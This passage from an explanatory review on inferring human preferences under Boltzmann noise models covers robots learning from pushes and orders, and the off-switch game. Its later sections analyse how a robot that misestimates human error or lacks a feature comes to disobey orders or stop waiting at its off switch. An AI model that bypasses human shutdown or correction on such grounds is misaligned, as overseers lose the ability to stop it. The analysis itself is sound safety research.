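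| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the worker's protest |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed script and ignores rewards | Zero for everything | The worker wanted nothing |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The worker wanted to protest, just as they want everything else they do |
| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The worker wanted to do anything except protest |

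A preference for short programs can do little to exclude the three pairs in the table, because they are all nearly as simple as the simplest pair that reproduces the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function in any such pair generates the behaviour, so the behaviour is hardly more complex than the simplest pair. Each pair in the table needs only the program for the behaviour and a few more instructions.

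The same method shows that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also reverse what the planner does with rewards, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few instructions at most. In a Boltzmann model, reversing the planner means changing the sign of β, and (−β) × (−U) = βU. A worker who wants to be treated unfairly and has β = −1 therefore acts like one who wants to be treated fairly and has β = 1. The usual rule that β cannot be negative excludes the first worker, but it rests on the assumption that people tend towards what they value, which no record of choices could confirm.

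Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the three pairs in the table. They note that it must describe biases in detail, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for making them.

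This last part of the case is the weakest. It shows that a reasonable account would be long, but the behaviour it has to explain is complicated too. If people do pursue goals and make characteristic mistakes, a description of those goals and mistakes might be the shortest program for what they do. But even if the conjecture is false, the three pairs are still within a few instructions of the simplest pair, and the opposite reward function is about as simple as the right one, so simplicity could favour the reasonable account only by a small margin.

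### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which cannot be learned from observation. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational. They hope that a few minimal assumptions will let the observer infer the rest from data.

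Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this hope in simulation. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate how the person plans and used it to infer rewards from the behaviour of twelve kinds of simulated people. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks or gave in to temptation, and half of the twelve kinds chose with Boltzmann noise. All moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties.

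The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward an assistant would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards. When the network first learned from simulated optimal behaviour and then adjusted its planner and rewards together, it scored 86% on average. It scored 90% when the researchers supplied the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. It scored 3% with neither the simulated behaviour nor the supplied rewards. The same network scored 80% when the researchers assumed Boltzmann choice throughout and 67% when they assumed perfect choice.

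On new grids with the walls moved, the failed version predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, while the version that began from optimal behaviour predicted 64%. Yet the failed version recovered almost nothing of the agent's rewards. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a good fit to behaviour did not show that the inferred rewards were right.

Shah and colleagues caution that imitating a planner with a network introduces errors. For the optimal agent, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned models recovered about 87%. The researchers also call the assumption of one planner across tasks very strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Their results come entirely from simulated agents on simple grids, so we cannot infer from them how well the assumptions hold for people.

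We can apply the same assumptions to the protest, taking "close to optimal" to mean that the observer gives β = 0.1 a prior probability of 1% instead of 50%. One protest then has a ratio of 40 at a cost of 4, close to the original 49. At a cost of 8 the ratio is 36, about a tenth of the 355 it would be if β were known to be 1. The assumption restores much less of the evidence from the very costly protest because even a small suspicion of noise is enough to explain an act that would be extremely unlikely for a reliable person.

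Knowing the worker's rewards in some tasks helps more. Suppose the observer knows that the worker had no grievance before the employer changed the shifts and complied on each of the twenty days before the change. A contented worker with β = 0.1 would very rarely comply every day, so the observer becomes nearly certain that β is 1. If the worker protests after the change, the ratio is 49 at a cost of 4 and about 229 at a cost of 8, so between these two costs the costlier protest is again the stronger evidence.

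These twenty days help the observer estimate noise. They are not evidence against the grievance, which had not yet arisen. The inference still assumes that β stayed the same after the change and that the worker complied because they were choosing reliably, though they may have complied out of habit.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from several imperfect people and a declared limit on how far each one falls short of the best behaviour, and it uses no probabilities of error. For each person it finds the set of reward functions consistent with that limit, then keeps only the functions that belong to every set.

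With a limit of this kind, a higher cost again makes a single protest stronger evidence of a grievance. Suppose the observer assumes that no worker gives up more than 5 units of utility by mistake. A protest at a cost of 4 rules out nothing, because a contented worker would lose only 4. A protest at a cost of 8 rules out the contented worker and requires a grievance of at least 3. If the limit is 1, the costlier protest requires a grievance of at least 7, which rules out both hypotheses, and the observer learns that the list of hypotheses is too short. The method replaces a guess about β with a guess about the largest mistake a worker could make, so a manager who thinks workers could lose as much as 10 units by mistake still learns nothing from either protest.

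Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls against Bob with a hand that almost certainly beats his. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. We could tell them apart if we could inspect her decision procedure and knew what its parts stood for. Similarly, if a worker spent weeks planning a protest and wrote down the likely consequences, an observer has reason, apart from the protest itself, to doubt that it was a slip.

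### When the noise level varies with the situation

People choose less reliably when they are tired or face an unfamiliar task, so using a single β for everything a person does is hard to defend. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman in which β depends on the question and on who is answering it. Kaufmann and colleagues regard estimating β in practice, including how it changes with fatigue, as an open research problem.

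Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s), which can vary with the situation s. The probability of a course of action then depends on the sum of β(s) × reward(s) over the situations the person passes through. The formula contains only the products, so a larger reward and a higher β(s) have the same effect. Lerner notes that data from only one person cannot separate the reward from the reliability β(s). If a situation had little influence on the person's choices, an observer cannot tell whether the person cared little about it or was choosing badly there.

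If β may be different after the employer changes the shifts, the observer can no longer use the worker's twenty quiet days as evidence of how reliably the worker chooses now. The ratio for one protest then falls back from 49 to 3.4 at a cost of 4, and from 229 to 1.8 at a cost of 8.

The loss is greater still if the observer fits β to the protest separately under each hypothesis. For a contented worker, the best fit is β = 0, which makes a protest as likely as compliance. For an aggrieved worker at a cost of 4, the best fit is a very large β, which makes a protest almost certain, so the ratio cannot exceed 2. At a cost of 8, a protest is an error for both workers, so the best fit is β = 0 for both. The ratio is then 1, and the observer learns nothing about the grievance. A model with this much freedom lets the observer assume noise exactly where dissent occurs and still treat ordinary compliance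 as a reliable sign of contentment.

Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate planners of this kind. Some people had suggested to them that requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate explanations. They answer that one could divide all situations into two groups and use one degenerate pair in each. They also describe a legitimate use for a planner that is rational in some situations and indifferent to rewards in others. If somebody is drugged or manipulated, we would not want to infer new preferences from their behaviour. Perhaps their preferences are unchanged and their behaviour no longer expresses them.

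An employer could treat a worker's protest as noise, claiming that agitators had manipulated the worker. The worker could treat the days of compliance as noise, claiming that fear of being fired made honest choice impossible. The employer assigns a low β to the protest and the worker assigns it to the compliance, and both accounts can fit the same record. To choose between them, the observer has to find out what the agitators or the managers did.

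Lerner's own remedy is to observe several people who share one reward function but each have their own β(s), so that differences in their behavior count as differences in reliability. Lerner ran few of the planned experiments and reports only preliminary success with simulated agents built to follow the model. A shared reward function is a reasonable assumption when an experimenter has given everyone the same goal, but a poor one for a workplace where only some people have a grievance. Suppose twenty workers face the new shifts and one protests at a cost of 4, with each worker's β equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. An observer who assumes that all twenty want the same thing has ruled out in advance that the protester wants something different. The nineteen who comply convince this observer that all twenty are contented, so the observer concludes with a probability of 96% that the protester is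 noisy.

A safer way to let β vary is to tie it to conditions the observer can measure without knowing what the person chose, such as hours without sleep or seconds allowed for the decision. The observer can estimate the effect of those conditions from other choices, then apply the same β whether the person protests or complies. If a protesting worker was rested and had a week to decide, the observer has no grounds for a low β. If the worker had been awake for thirty hours, the observer should give less weight to the protest, and also to the compliance of colleagues who had been awake as long.

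## Choices that no hypothesis in the model can explain

So far, the observer's hypotheses have included the true reason for the worker's behaviour. Suppose instead that the worker protests out of loyalty to a colleague the employer dismissed, and that protesting is worth 12 to them. The observer has no hypothesis about loyalty and still considers only a grievance of 0 or 6, with β equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.

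At a cost of 8, a loyal worker with β = 1 gains 4 by protesting and does so with probability 0.982. The observer has no hypothesis that includes loyalty, and protesting loses utility under both of the hypotheses it does have. After one protest, it is therefore 99.5% sure that the worker is noisy, meaning that the worker acts almost at random. Its confidence grows as the worker keeps acting on loyalty, and exceeds 99.9% after five protests in a row. An observer who had given loyalty a prior probability of 1% would, after those five protests, assign 77% probability to loyalty and 29% to noise (the two overlap, since a loyal worker can also be noisy).

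Bobu and colleagues designed their robot to detect this kind of failure. They point out that a system can carefully track its uncertainty and still go wrong, because it only compares its hypotheses with one another, without checking whether all of them may be false.

### A robot arm with a missing feature

The researchers' robot arm moves a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. It can represent three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from the laptop. A reward function is a set of three weights, written θ, for how much each concern matters. They allowed each weight to be 0, 0.5 or 1, then scaled every set to the same overall length so that values of β would be comparable. This left 19 distinct reward functions. With nine possible values of β, from 0.01 to 100, the robot starts with 171 combinations of θ and β, all equally probable.

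A person then guides the arm through the whole movement. For each combination, the robot calculates how probable that path was:

P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the path under θ) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible path under θ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with cost in place of negative utility. The robot then applies Bayes' rule. The researchers could not sum over the infinitely many possible paths, so they approximated the sum with 1,500 paths that a planning program had optimised for randomly chosen weights.

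The robot first received a computer-generated path that was ideal for keeping the cup near the table. Its belief concentrated on the right reward function and the highest β. When a real person demonstrated the same aim less precisely, the robot still found the right reward function, with a somewhat lower β. The third path, also computer-generated, was ideal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for this aim. Its belief spread roughly evenly over all 19 reward functions at the lowest values of β, although the demonstration contained no error.

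When β is close to 0, each of the 1,500 paths has a probability of about 1 in 1,500 under every reward function. Raising β makes the demonstrated path more probable only if that path costs less than the average of the 1,500. If it costs more than average under all 19 reward functions, the lowest β fits best under each of them. At that β, the reward functions all make nearly the same prediction, so the demonstration gives the robot no reason to prefer one to another. The low β therefore shows that the person did no better than someone picking a path at random, under any reward function the robot considers.

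Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence, meaning how well its hypotheses explain a person's input. They tested the idea on demonstrations from 12 volunteers.

| What the volunteers aimed for | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward function with high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
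| Keep the cup away from the body | No | No clear reward function, and the lowest β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high β for avoiding the laptop; for others, the lowest β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several candidates from one demonstration, and the right one from all 12 together |

The third row contains the most serious mistake. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred a preference the volunteers did not mean to express, and because β was high, it did not reveal the mistake.

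The fourth row shows the opposite problem. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most volunteers lowered the cup gradually, as people naturally do, so their demonstrations looked noisy.

Pooling demonstrations helped in that case, but not with the missing feature. When the researchers combined all 12 paths that avoided the body in the second row, the robot assigned even more probability to the lowest β. The volunteers had all departed from the model for the same reason, yet 12 people moving the arm aimlessly could have produced much the same estimate. Somebody would have to examine the paths themselves to discover that the departures had something in common.

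### What discounting achieved in the user study

In a second set of experiments, people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot had to respond too quickly to update the full joint belief, so Bobu and colleagues estimated β from wasted effort. They compared the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Somebody who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes little effort. If they want to tilt the cup upright instead, they may also lower it slightly, but a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so the estimated β is low.

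The robot converts this estimate into a probability that a feature in its model explains the push. The researchers calibrated this conversion using pushes from 12 other people to whom they had assigned aims. The higher the probability, the more the robot changes its weights.

Twelve people aged 18 to 30, who had never used the robot, took part in the main study. Each did four tasks with two versions of the robot, without knowing how either worked. One version estimated β from each push, while the other used a fixed β and learned from every push as though a known feature explained it. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot could represent the relevant feature in one task of each pair. The researchers showed everyone the path to teach, so that differences in taste would not affect the results.

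When the robot lacked the feature, the version that estimated β ended up with less error in the features of its path (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). The two versions did not differ significantly on either measure when the robot had the feature. Participants reported less unintended learning with the version that estimated β.

Participants did not report that the robot completed the tasks or understood them any better when it discounted their pushes. Discounting kept the robot from learning something false but, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, could not teach it to hold the cup upright. It was still useful, because with a fixed β the robot had treated attempts to straighten the cup as a preference about the cup's height, and its path began to oscillate. The study had only 12 participants, 10 of whom had a technical background.

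### Two readings of a low β

A low β can mean that the person chose badly or that the model lacks something the person cares about, and the calculation is the same in both cases. If the person is unreliable, the observer should also give less weight to their other choices made under similar conditions. If the model is incomplete, the low β applies only to choices affected by the missing value, and the observer should look for a new hypothesis.

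The volunteers' demonstrations favour the second reading. The same 12 people looked reliable when they protected the laptop and erratic when they protected themselves. They used the same arm for much the same movement, so their skill is unlikely to have changed. Similarly, if the worker makes sensible choices about overtime, leave and swapping shifts, and only the protest looks random, the observer has probably left out a reason for protesting.

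This comparison is inconclusive, because someone can be careful about overtime and rash about protests. Bobu and colleagues also admit that their method cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a failure of the Boltzmann model itself. People whose errors follow a pattern the formula does not describe may receive a low β even when their values are on the robot's list.

A missing value is even harder to detect when the robot can interpret its effects as slight noise, which Bobu and colleagues regard as perhaps the greatest limitation of their method. They expect this to get worse with larger hypothesis spaces, which are more likely to contain some reward function that fits any single act. So although a low β is a reason to suspect that something is missing, the model may still be incomplete when β is high.

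### Whether to ask or carry on

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should suspect its model when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold under every reward function it can consider. If the robot and the person are working on something together, it could then, for example, stop and ask for clarification. If it is doing a task beside a person who occasionally intervenes, it could instead ignore the input and carry on. The arm would still give way to a push, but would then return to its planned path without learning from it.

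The main reason for the robot to ask about the push is that only the person knows what the robot has failed to consider. A robot that dismisses the push will repeat the mistake, and the person will have to push again. But asking takes time, and the answer is useful only if somebody can add the missing feature. If the robot can only ask whether the cup should be nearer the table or further from the laptop, a person worried about spilled coffee has no good answer.

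Dismissing inputs that no hypothesis explains avoids the false learning that participants complained about, and it keeps the robot working. People bump into a moving arm by accident, and a robot that stopped to ask questions after every bump would be of little use. But the robot discards the inputs most likely to reveal what its model lacks. It also continues its original plan, which is unacceptable if the plan will pour coffee onto someone.

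An employer who dismisses a protest as noise makes the same presumption, because the new shifts stay in force. But a protest is seldom an accident, and the employer can find out the reason by asking.

### When a robot should obey an order it cannot explain

An order, unlike a push, names a complete action, so the robot can carry it out without understanding the reason for it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when it should do so. In each round of the paper's game, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot takes that action or a different one. Both gain or lose by the same reward function, which the person knows and the robot has to infer from the orders. The person chooses orders by the Boltzmann rule and so sometimes gives a bad one.

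Suppose a person has asked for tea almost every morning for a year and today asks for coffee. A blindly obedient robot brings coffee, but a robot that infers preferences may conclude that the person misspoke and bring tea.

Milli and colleagues prove that the inferring robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, if its model of the person is right. The reward in their game is a weighted sum of an action's features, so the expected reward of any action depends only on the average of the robot's belief about the weights (the posterior mean). The robot takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is always among its options, so its expected reward is never lower than it would be if it obeyed. It does strictly better unless the person never errs, in which case always obeying is best. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot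 eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

The proof no longer holds if the robot's model is wrong. For example, a person might ask for coffee because a guest who dislikes tea is coming. If the robot's model has no feature for guests, the robot disobeys even though the order matters that morning.

Milli and colleagues simulated a game with ten actions and ten features, drawing the weights and feature values at random, and gave the robot either too few features or too many. They divide by β, so their setting of 2 corresponds to β = 0.5 here. A robot that lacked some features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but it still did better than one that always obeyed, and its advantage approached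 the maximum possible as it received more orders.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the robot knows only one of the ten features. The best action is then either the one with the most of that feature or the one with the least, depending on whether the robot believes that more is better or worse. None of the other eight actions can be best under any weight, so the robot treats an order for any of them as a mistake and refuses it. Extra features make the robot refuse less often because they give it more ways to interpret an order as sensible.

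Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model. This seems to conflict with Bobu and colleagues' warning that a larger hypothesis space makes missing features harder to detect. Both can be right, because a system with more hypotheses is less likely to treat a choice as an error but more likely to infer the wrong reason for it. A wrong reason may do little harm when a robot is taking orders, because the robot still does what the person asked. It matters more if the robot later applies that reason when nobody has given an order.

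### Wrong β and a test for missing features

A robot may also have all the right features but the wrong β. Milli and colleagues show that the effect of this error depends on how the robot estimates the weights. A maximum likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable, ignoring any prior. If the robot's β is half the true value, the estimated weights are twice as large, which cancels the error. The robot still ranks the actions in the same order, so its behaviour does not change.

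The posterior mean lacks this protection because the prior makes some sizes of weight more probable than others, and the prior's influence depends on β. A robot that uses the posterior mean would be optimal if its β were right, but it can go wrong otherwise.

The same contrast appears in the original example, where a protest costs 4 and the worker's grievance is either 0 or 6. The protest is more probable under a grievance of 6 whether β is 1 or 0.1, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 6 at both values. But the posterior mean is 2.0 at β = 1 and only 0.08 at β = 0.1.

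Maximum likelihood achieves this stability by ignoring the prior, which is unwise if surveys show that only one worker in a hundred has a grievance. If the grievance could have any strength, its estimated strength after one protest would grow without limit. The stability also requires that the robot can rescale the weights, which Bobu and colleagues rule out by fixing the length of the weight vector. Rescaling doesn't help an observer who wrongly assigns a low β to protests and a high β to compliance, because no single rescaling can correct both.

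Milli and colleagues use another property of maximum likelihood to test for missing features. They prove that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate will follow the first order it receives if some set of weights would make that order the best choice. So if the robot would refuse a first order, no set of weights in its hypothesis space makes that order the best choice.

The test begins with a period of obedience, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. The robot carries out each order and checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. If it would have refused more than a small share of the orders, its model probably lacks something, and it goes on obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm those with complete models.

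However, the test misses small gaps in the robot's set of features. With ten actions and nine features, every action is the best one under some set of weights, barring exact coincidences in the feature values. This is because ten points in nine dimensions form the corners of a shape like a triangle or a pyramid, and each corner lies furthest out in some direction. So if a robot lacks only one of the ten features, some set of weights will explain any first order, and the robot will pass the test. This may do little harm when all the features tend to matter equally, as in the simulations, but it could do a great deal of harm if the missing feature were the one the person cared about most.

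When the robot in Milli and colleagues' game receives an order it can't explain, it gives up its own judgement and obeys, whereas a robot arm that dismisses an unexplained push returns to its own plan. Obedience is the better default when the person's mistakes would do little harm compared with the harm the robot could do by acting on an incomplete model. That may not be the case when the person giving the orders is a toddler.

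### How assumed error weakens the off switch

A person who sees a robot disobeying may want to switch it off, and the robot may be able to prevent this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot that wants only to benefit a person would leave the switch working. The robot has a plan whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. Only the person knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

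The incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

incentive = E[P(allow | U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If the person never errs, this incentive cannot be negative, because the person allows good plans and stops bad ones. The robot therefore loses nothing by waiting, and it gains if the plan might be bad.

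Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the person err by the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the plan is worth either 4 or −4 to the person.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Person's β | Chance that the person decides correctly | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No errors | 100% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1 | 98.2% | 2.4 | 3.13 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 59.9% | 2.4 | 1.60 |
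| 99% | 1 | 98.2% | 3.92 | 3.89 |

Because the possible gain and loss are equal in this example, the robot should wait only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot is. At 80% confidence, it waits for a person with β = 1 but not for one with β = 0.1. At 99% confidence, it doesn't wait even for the person with β = 1, who decides correctly more than 98% of the time, and if it were certain, it would wait only for someone who never errs.

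Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a large red off switch. But the argument assumes that the robot estimates human error correctly. Suppose a person repeatedly stops a robot for a reason outside its hypothesis space. If the robot estimates β, the person's rationality, from those stops and treats it as a fact about the person, the estimate falls, and eventually the robot no longer waits for permission. The robot becomes harder to stop because its model is incomplete, which is when the person most needs the switch.

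*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs about the plan and any pattern of human error. The person's error rate can depend on whether the plan is good or bad. Acting at once is then better than waiting if the expected loss from good plans the person would wrongly stop exceeds the expected loss the person would prevent by stopping bad ones. An overall figure for human reliability is therefore not enough to determine whether the robot should wait. If the robot believes most of its plans are good, a nervous supervisor who stops many good ones gives it more reason to bypass the switch than a lax one who allows a few bad ones.

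Wängberg and colleagues model error by treating a person who sometimes chooses wrongly as one who sometimes wants the worst outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this unrealistic and object that the robot never learns anything about the person's preferences. In their own version, the person first compares several pairs of options, and the robot estimates the person's utilities from the answers. The person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, because they are harder to tell apart, much as in a Boltzmann model.

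A robot with no uncertainty about these utilities provably never has reason to defer to such a person. In 1,000 simulations where robots learned from 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, even though that estimate could be wrong. Robots that kept a measure of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and the three methods of calculating it gave similar results. The decision to defer therefore depends on how much uncertainty the robot's model represents, whether or not that amount is justified.

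A robot is less likely to defer to a person when there is a penalty for asking. If the person never errs and the robot is certain, waiting and acting are equally good as long as there is no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any penalty, the certain robot stops deferring even to a person who never errs.

A limited model can also make a sensible person look error-prone when that person's values conflict. Suppose the worker values both the family's income and fair treatment, and has no fixed rate at which to trade one against the other. Faced with the same choice twice, the worker may favor income on Monday and fair treatment on Tuesday. An observer who assumes a single utility for each option sees inconsistent choices and infers a low β. Benavoli and colleagues show that the apparent noise is greatest when the two values conflict most. Their proof assumes that the worker's weighting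 varies randomly around a stable average, but people may not settle such conflicts that way.

Their remedy is to let people answer that they cannot compare two options. They criticise developers of language models for usually forcing people to choose an answer, because those choices then look like errors. In their model, a robot that represents both values and accepts "I cannot compare them" as an answer once again has no reason to bypass an otherwise rational person. A worker on a picket line has no equivalent way to say that the decision was close, so an observer would have to ask.

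Benavoli and colleagues propose leaving human error out of the calculation for the off switch itself. The robot would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority and compare its plans only after complying. They assume that people do not err about this instruction because it is simple enough to understand. The toddler in the car is an obvious counterexample, and the car would have to stop for the child. They reply that the surrounding system must make stopping safe, just as a pilot can take over when somebody switches off an aircraft's autopilot. Under this rule, the robot would obey a shutdown instruction however improbable it was and however low the robot's estimate of β, and people would have to accept some mistaken stops.

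## What theorems and experiments show about a wrong model of human error

An observer who uses a Boltzmann model can be wrong about β, the kind of errors people make, or the options they were choosing among. More data corrects some of these mistakes and makes others worse. Researchers have studied these mistakes mainly with simulated people, because an experimenter who writes the reward function can measure how far the inferred one is from it.

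### Setting β too high or too low

In 2023, Ghosal and colleagues published a direct test of what happens when a robot assumes the wrong β. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and each reward function gave every colour a value. The robot had 1,000 candidate functions and five pieces of feedback, such as routes the person demonstrated or choices between two routes. One version of the robot assumed β = 1, another estimated β beforehand from tasks whose reward function it already knew, and a third had the true value.

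The researchers scored each version of the robot by regret, the share of the achievable reward that an assistant would lose by acting on what the robot inferred. When people made many more errors than β = 1 implies, the robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the one that estimated β, which did almost as well as the one given the true value. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, all three did about equally well. So overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

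Ghosal and colleagues support this finding with three propositions. According to the first, if the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, so a low β does no harm. This is too strong, because the proof assumes that any reward function under which the chosen option is best also makes that choice most probable. Suppose a worker who never errs has a grievance of 6 and protests at a cost of 4. At β = 1, the protest is more probable under a grievance of 12, so 6 is not the maximum likelihood estimate. But if the person never errs, the true reward function does make the chosen act at least as probable as random choice would, at any β.

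The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. At β = 0 it keeps its prior, and at very high β it discards almost every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best.

The third explains why this confidence is dangerous. If the person makes a mistake, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × the utility lost) under the true reward function, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose a contented worker protests by mistake and loses 4 units of utility. An observer who began with a 1% belief that the worker had a grievance ends up at 33% with β = 1 and at 97% with β = 2.

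Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that it is better to underestimate β slightly than to overestimate it. Their paper, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents a method that estimates a probability distribution over the long-run value of each action and derives the rewards from it. In a supplementary experiment, they simulated experts at four levels of β and ran the method on each expert, assuming each of the four values in turn. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds, and measured how much less probability the learner gave to the best action than the expert did. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one.

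Both sets of simulated experts followed the Boltzmann rule, so this agreement does not show that the advice holds for people who err in other ways. Bajgar and colleagues also gave their method an unusually good prior, which in their gridworlds was the distribution from which they had drawn the true rewards. A low β keeps the learner close to its prior, which does little harm when the prior is right.

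### When a low β is not the cautious choice

Ghosal and colleagues describe a low β as risk-averse because it keeps the robot from becoming too sure of one reward function. That description assumes the robot doesn't favour any reward function at the start. If the observer starts out nearly sure that the worker has no grievance, a low β leaves that belief almost unchanged.

The effect of a wrong β also depends on the cost of the act. Over a long record, the observer's conclusion depends on whether the worker protests more or less often than the break-even rate, at which protests and quiet days cancel out as evidence. The table compares the break-even rate with the worker's actual rate of protest, with the grievance again fixed at 0 or 6.

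| Cost | Worker | True β | Assumed β | Days with a protest | Break-even rate | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No grievance | 0.1 | 1 | 40% | 35% | Grievance (wrong) |
| 2 | Grievance of 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 60% | 65% | No grievance (wrong) |
| 4 | No grievance | 1 | 0.1 | 2% | 48% | No grievance (right) |
| 4 | Grievance of 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 88% | 48% | Grievance (right) |
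| 8 | Grievance of 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 12% | 38% | No grievance (wrong) |

The first four rows agree with the published advice. An observer who greatly overestimates β can grow surer of the wrong conclusion every week, while one who underestimates β eventually reaches the right one. In this model, underestimating β never reverses the long-run conclusion as long as the cost lies between 0 and the strength of the grievance, because the true rates of protest are then more extreme than the observer expects, and in the right direction.

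The last row is different because even an aggrieved worker loses more than they gain by protesting, and so protests on only 12% of days. An observer who assumes β = 0.1 expects an aggrieved worker to protest on 45% of days, and so treats the many days without a protest as evidence against a grievance. Suppose the worker protests twice in twenty working days, which is close to the average for an aggrieved worker. The odds from that record are about 13,000 to 1 for a grievance at β = 1, but 28 to 1 against one at β = 0.1.

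A slight underestimate of β does not cause this reversal. At a cost of 8 and a true β of 1, the observer reaches the wrong conclusion only if its β is below about 0.44. Bajgar and colleagues' advice therefore still holds as worded, but it does not justify setting β close to zero for costly dissent as a precaution.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that underestimating β made the inferred rewards less accurate, though it hardly changed regret. This is acceptable for an assistant that only needs to find the best route. It matters more if the observer wants to know how strongly a worker objects, for instance to decide on fair compensation.

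A wrong β can also lead a robot to ask for the wrong kind of evidence. In one simulation, people were very unreliable when demonstrating a route (β = 0.1) and very reliable when comparing two (β = 10). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both overestimated the reliability of demonstrations and underestimated that of comparisons. It therefore misjudged which would teach it more, and learned much less than a robot that used the correct values.

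### Measuring β on tasks with known rewards

The obvious remedy is to measure β, and Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people aged 21 to 58. The researchers knew the reward function because they had told each participant what every colour on the grid was worth. Participants then steered a marker across the grid at six steps a second, and the marker kept moving if they hesitated. They also compared pairs of finished routes, with no time limit.

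The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested the robot on the fifth. The robot learned better from demonstrations with the estimated β than with β = 1 (p = 0.02). The estimate made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). However, the 35 trials came from only seven people, and trials by the same person are not independent, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence.

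This kind of calibration requires people to adopt a reward function the experimenter gives them. People can easily do this with coloured tiles, but an experimenter can't assign a worker a sincere grievance and then count how often the worker protests by mistake. An employer could measure β on choices about overtime and apply it to protests, but only by assuming that the worker is equally reliable in both. Ghosal and colleagues found that such transfer can fail. When their simulated people were too optimistic about chance events, the best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next.

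### Errors that lean in one direction

The Boltzmann model treats human errors as random, but many real errors have a cause, such as impatience or misplaced confidence, that pushes people in the same direction each time.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot mistakes such errors for Boltzmann noise. An ideal planner values each action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, then takes the best one. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead. Others overestimated their control over chance events, expected good luck, or gave losses more weight than gains.

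The robot inferred the rewards using either the correct model of the bias or a Boltzmann model with β = 10. The researchers scored it by the probability it finally gave the true reward function. When the robot used the correct model, the type of bias made relatively little difference to the score. Using the Boltzmann model instead lowered the score far more, and the robot could end up giving the true reward function less probability than it had before seeing any behaviour.

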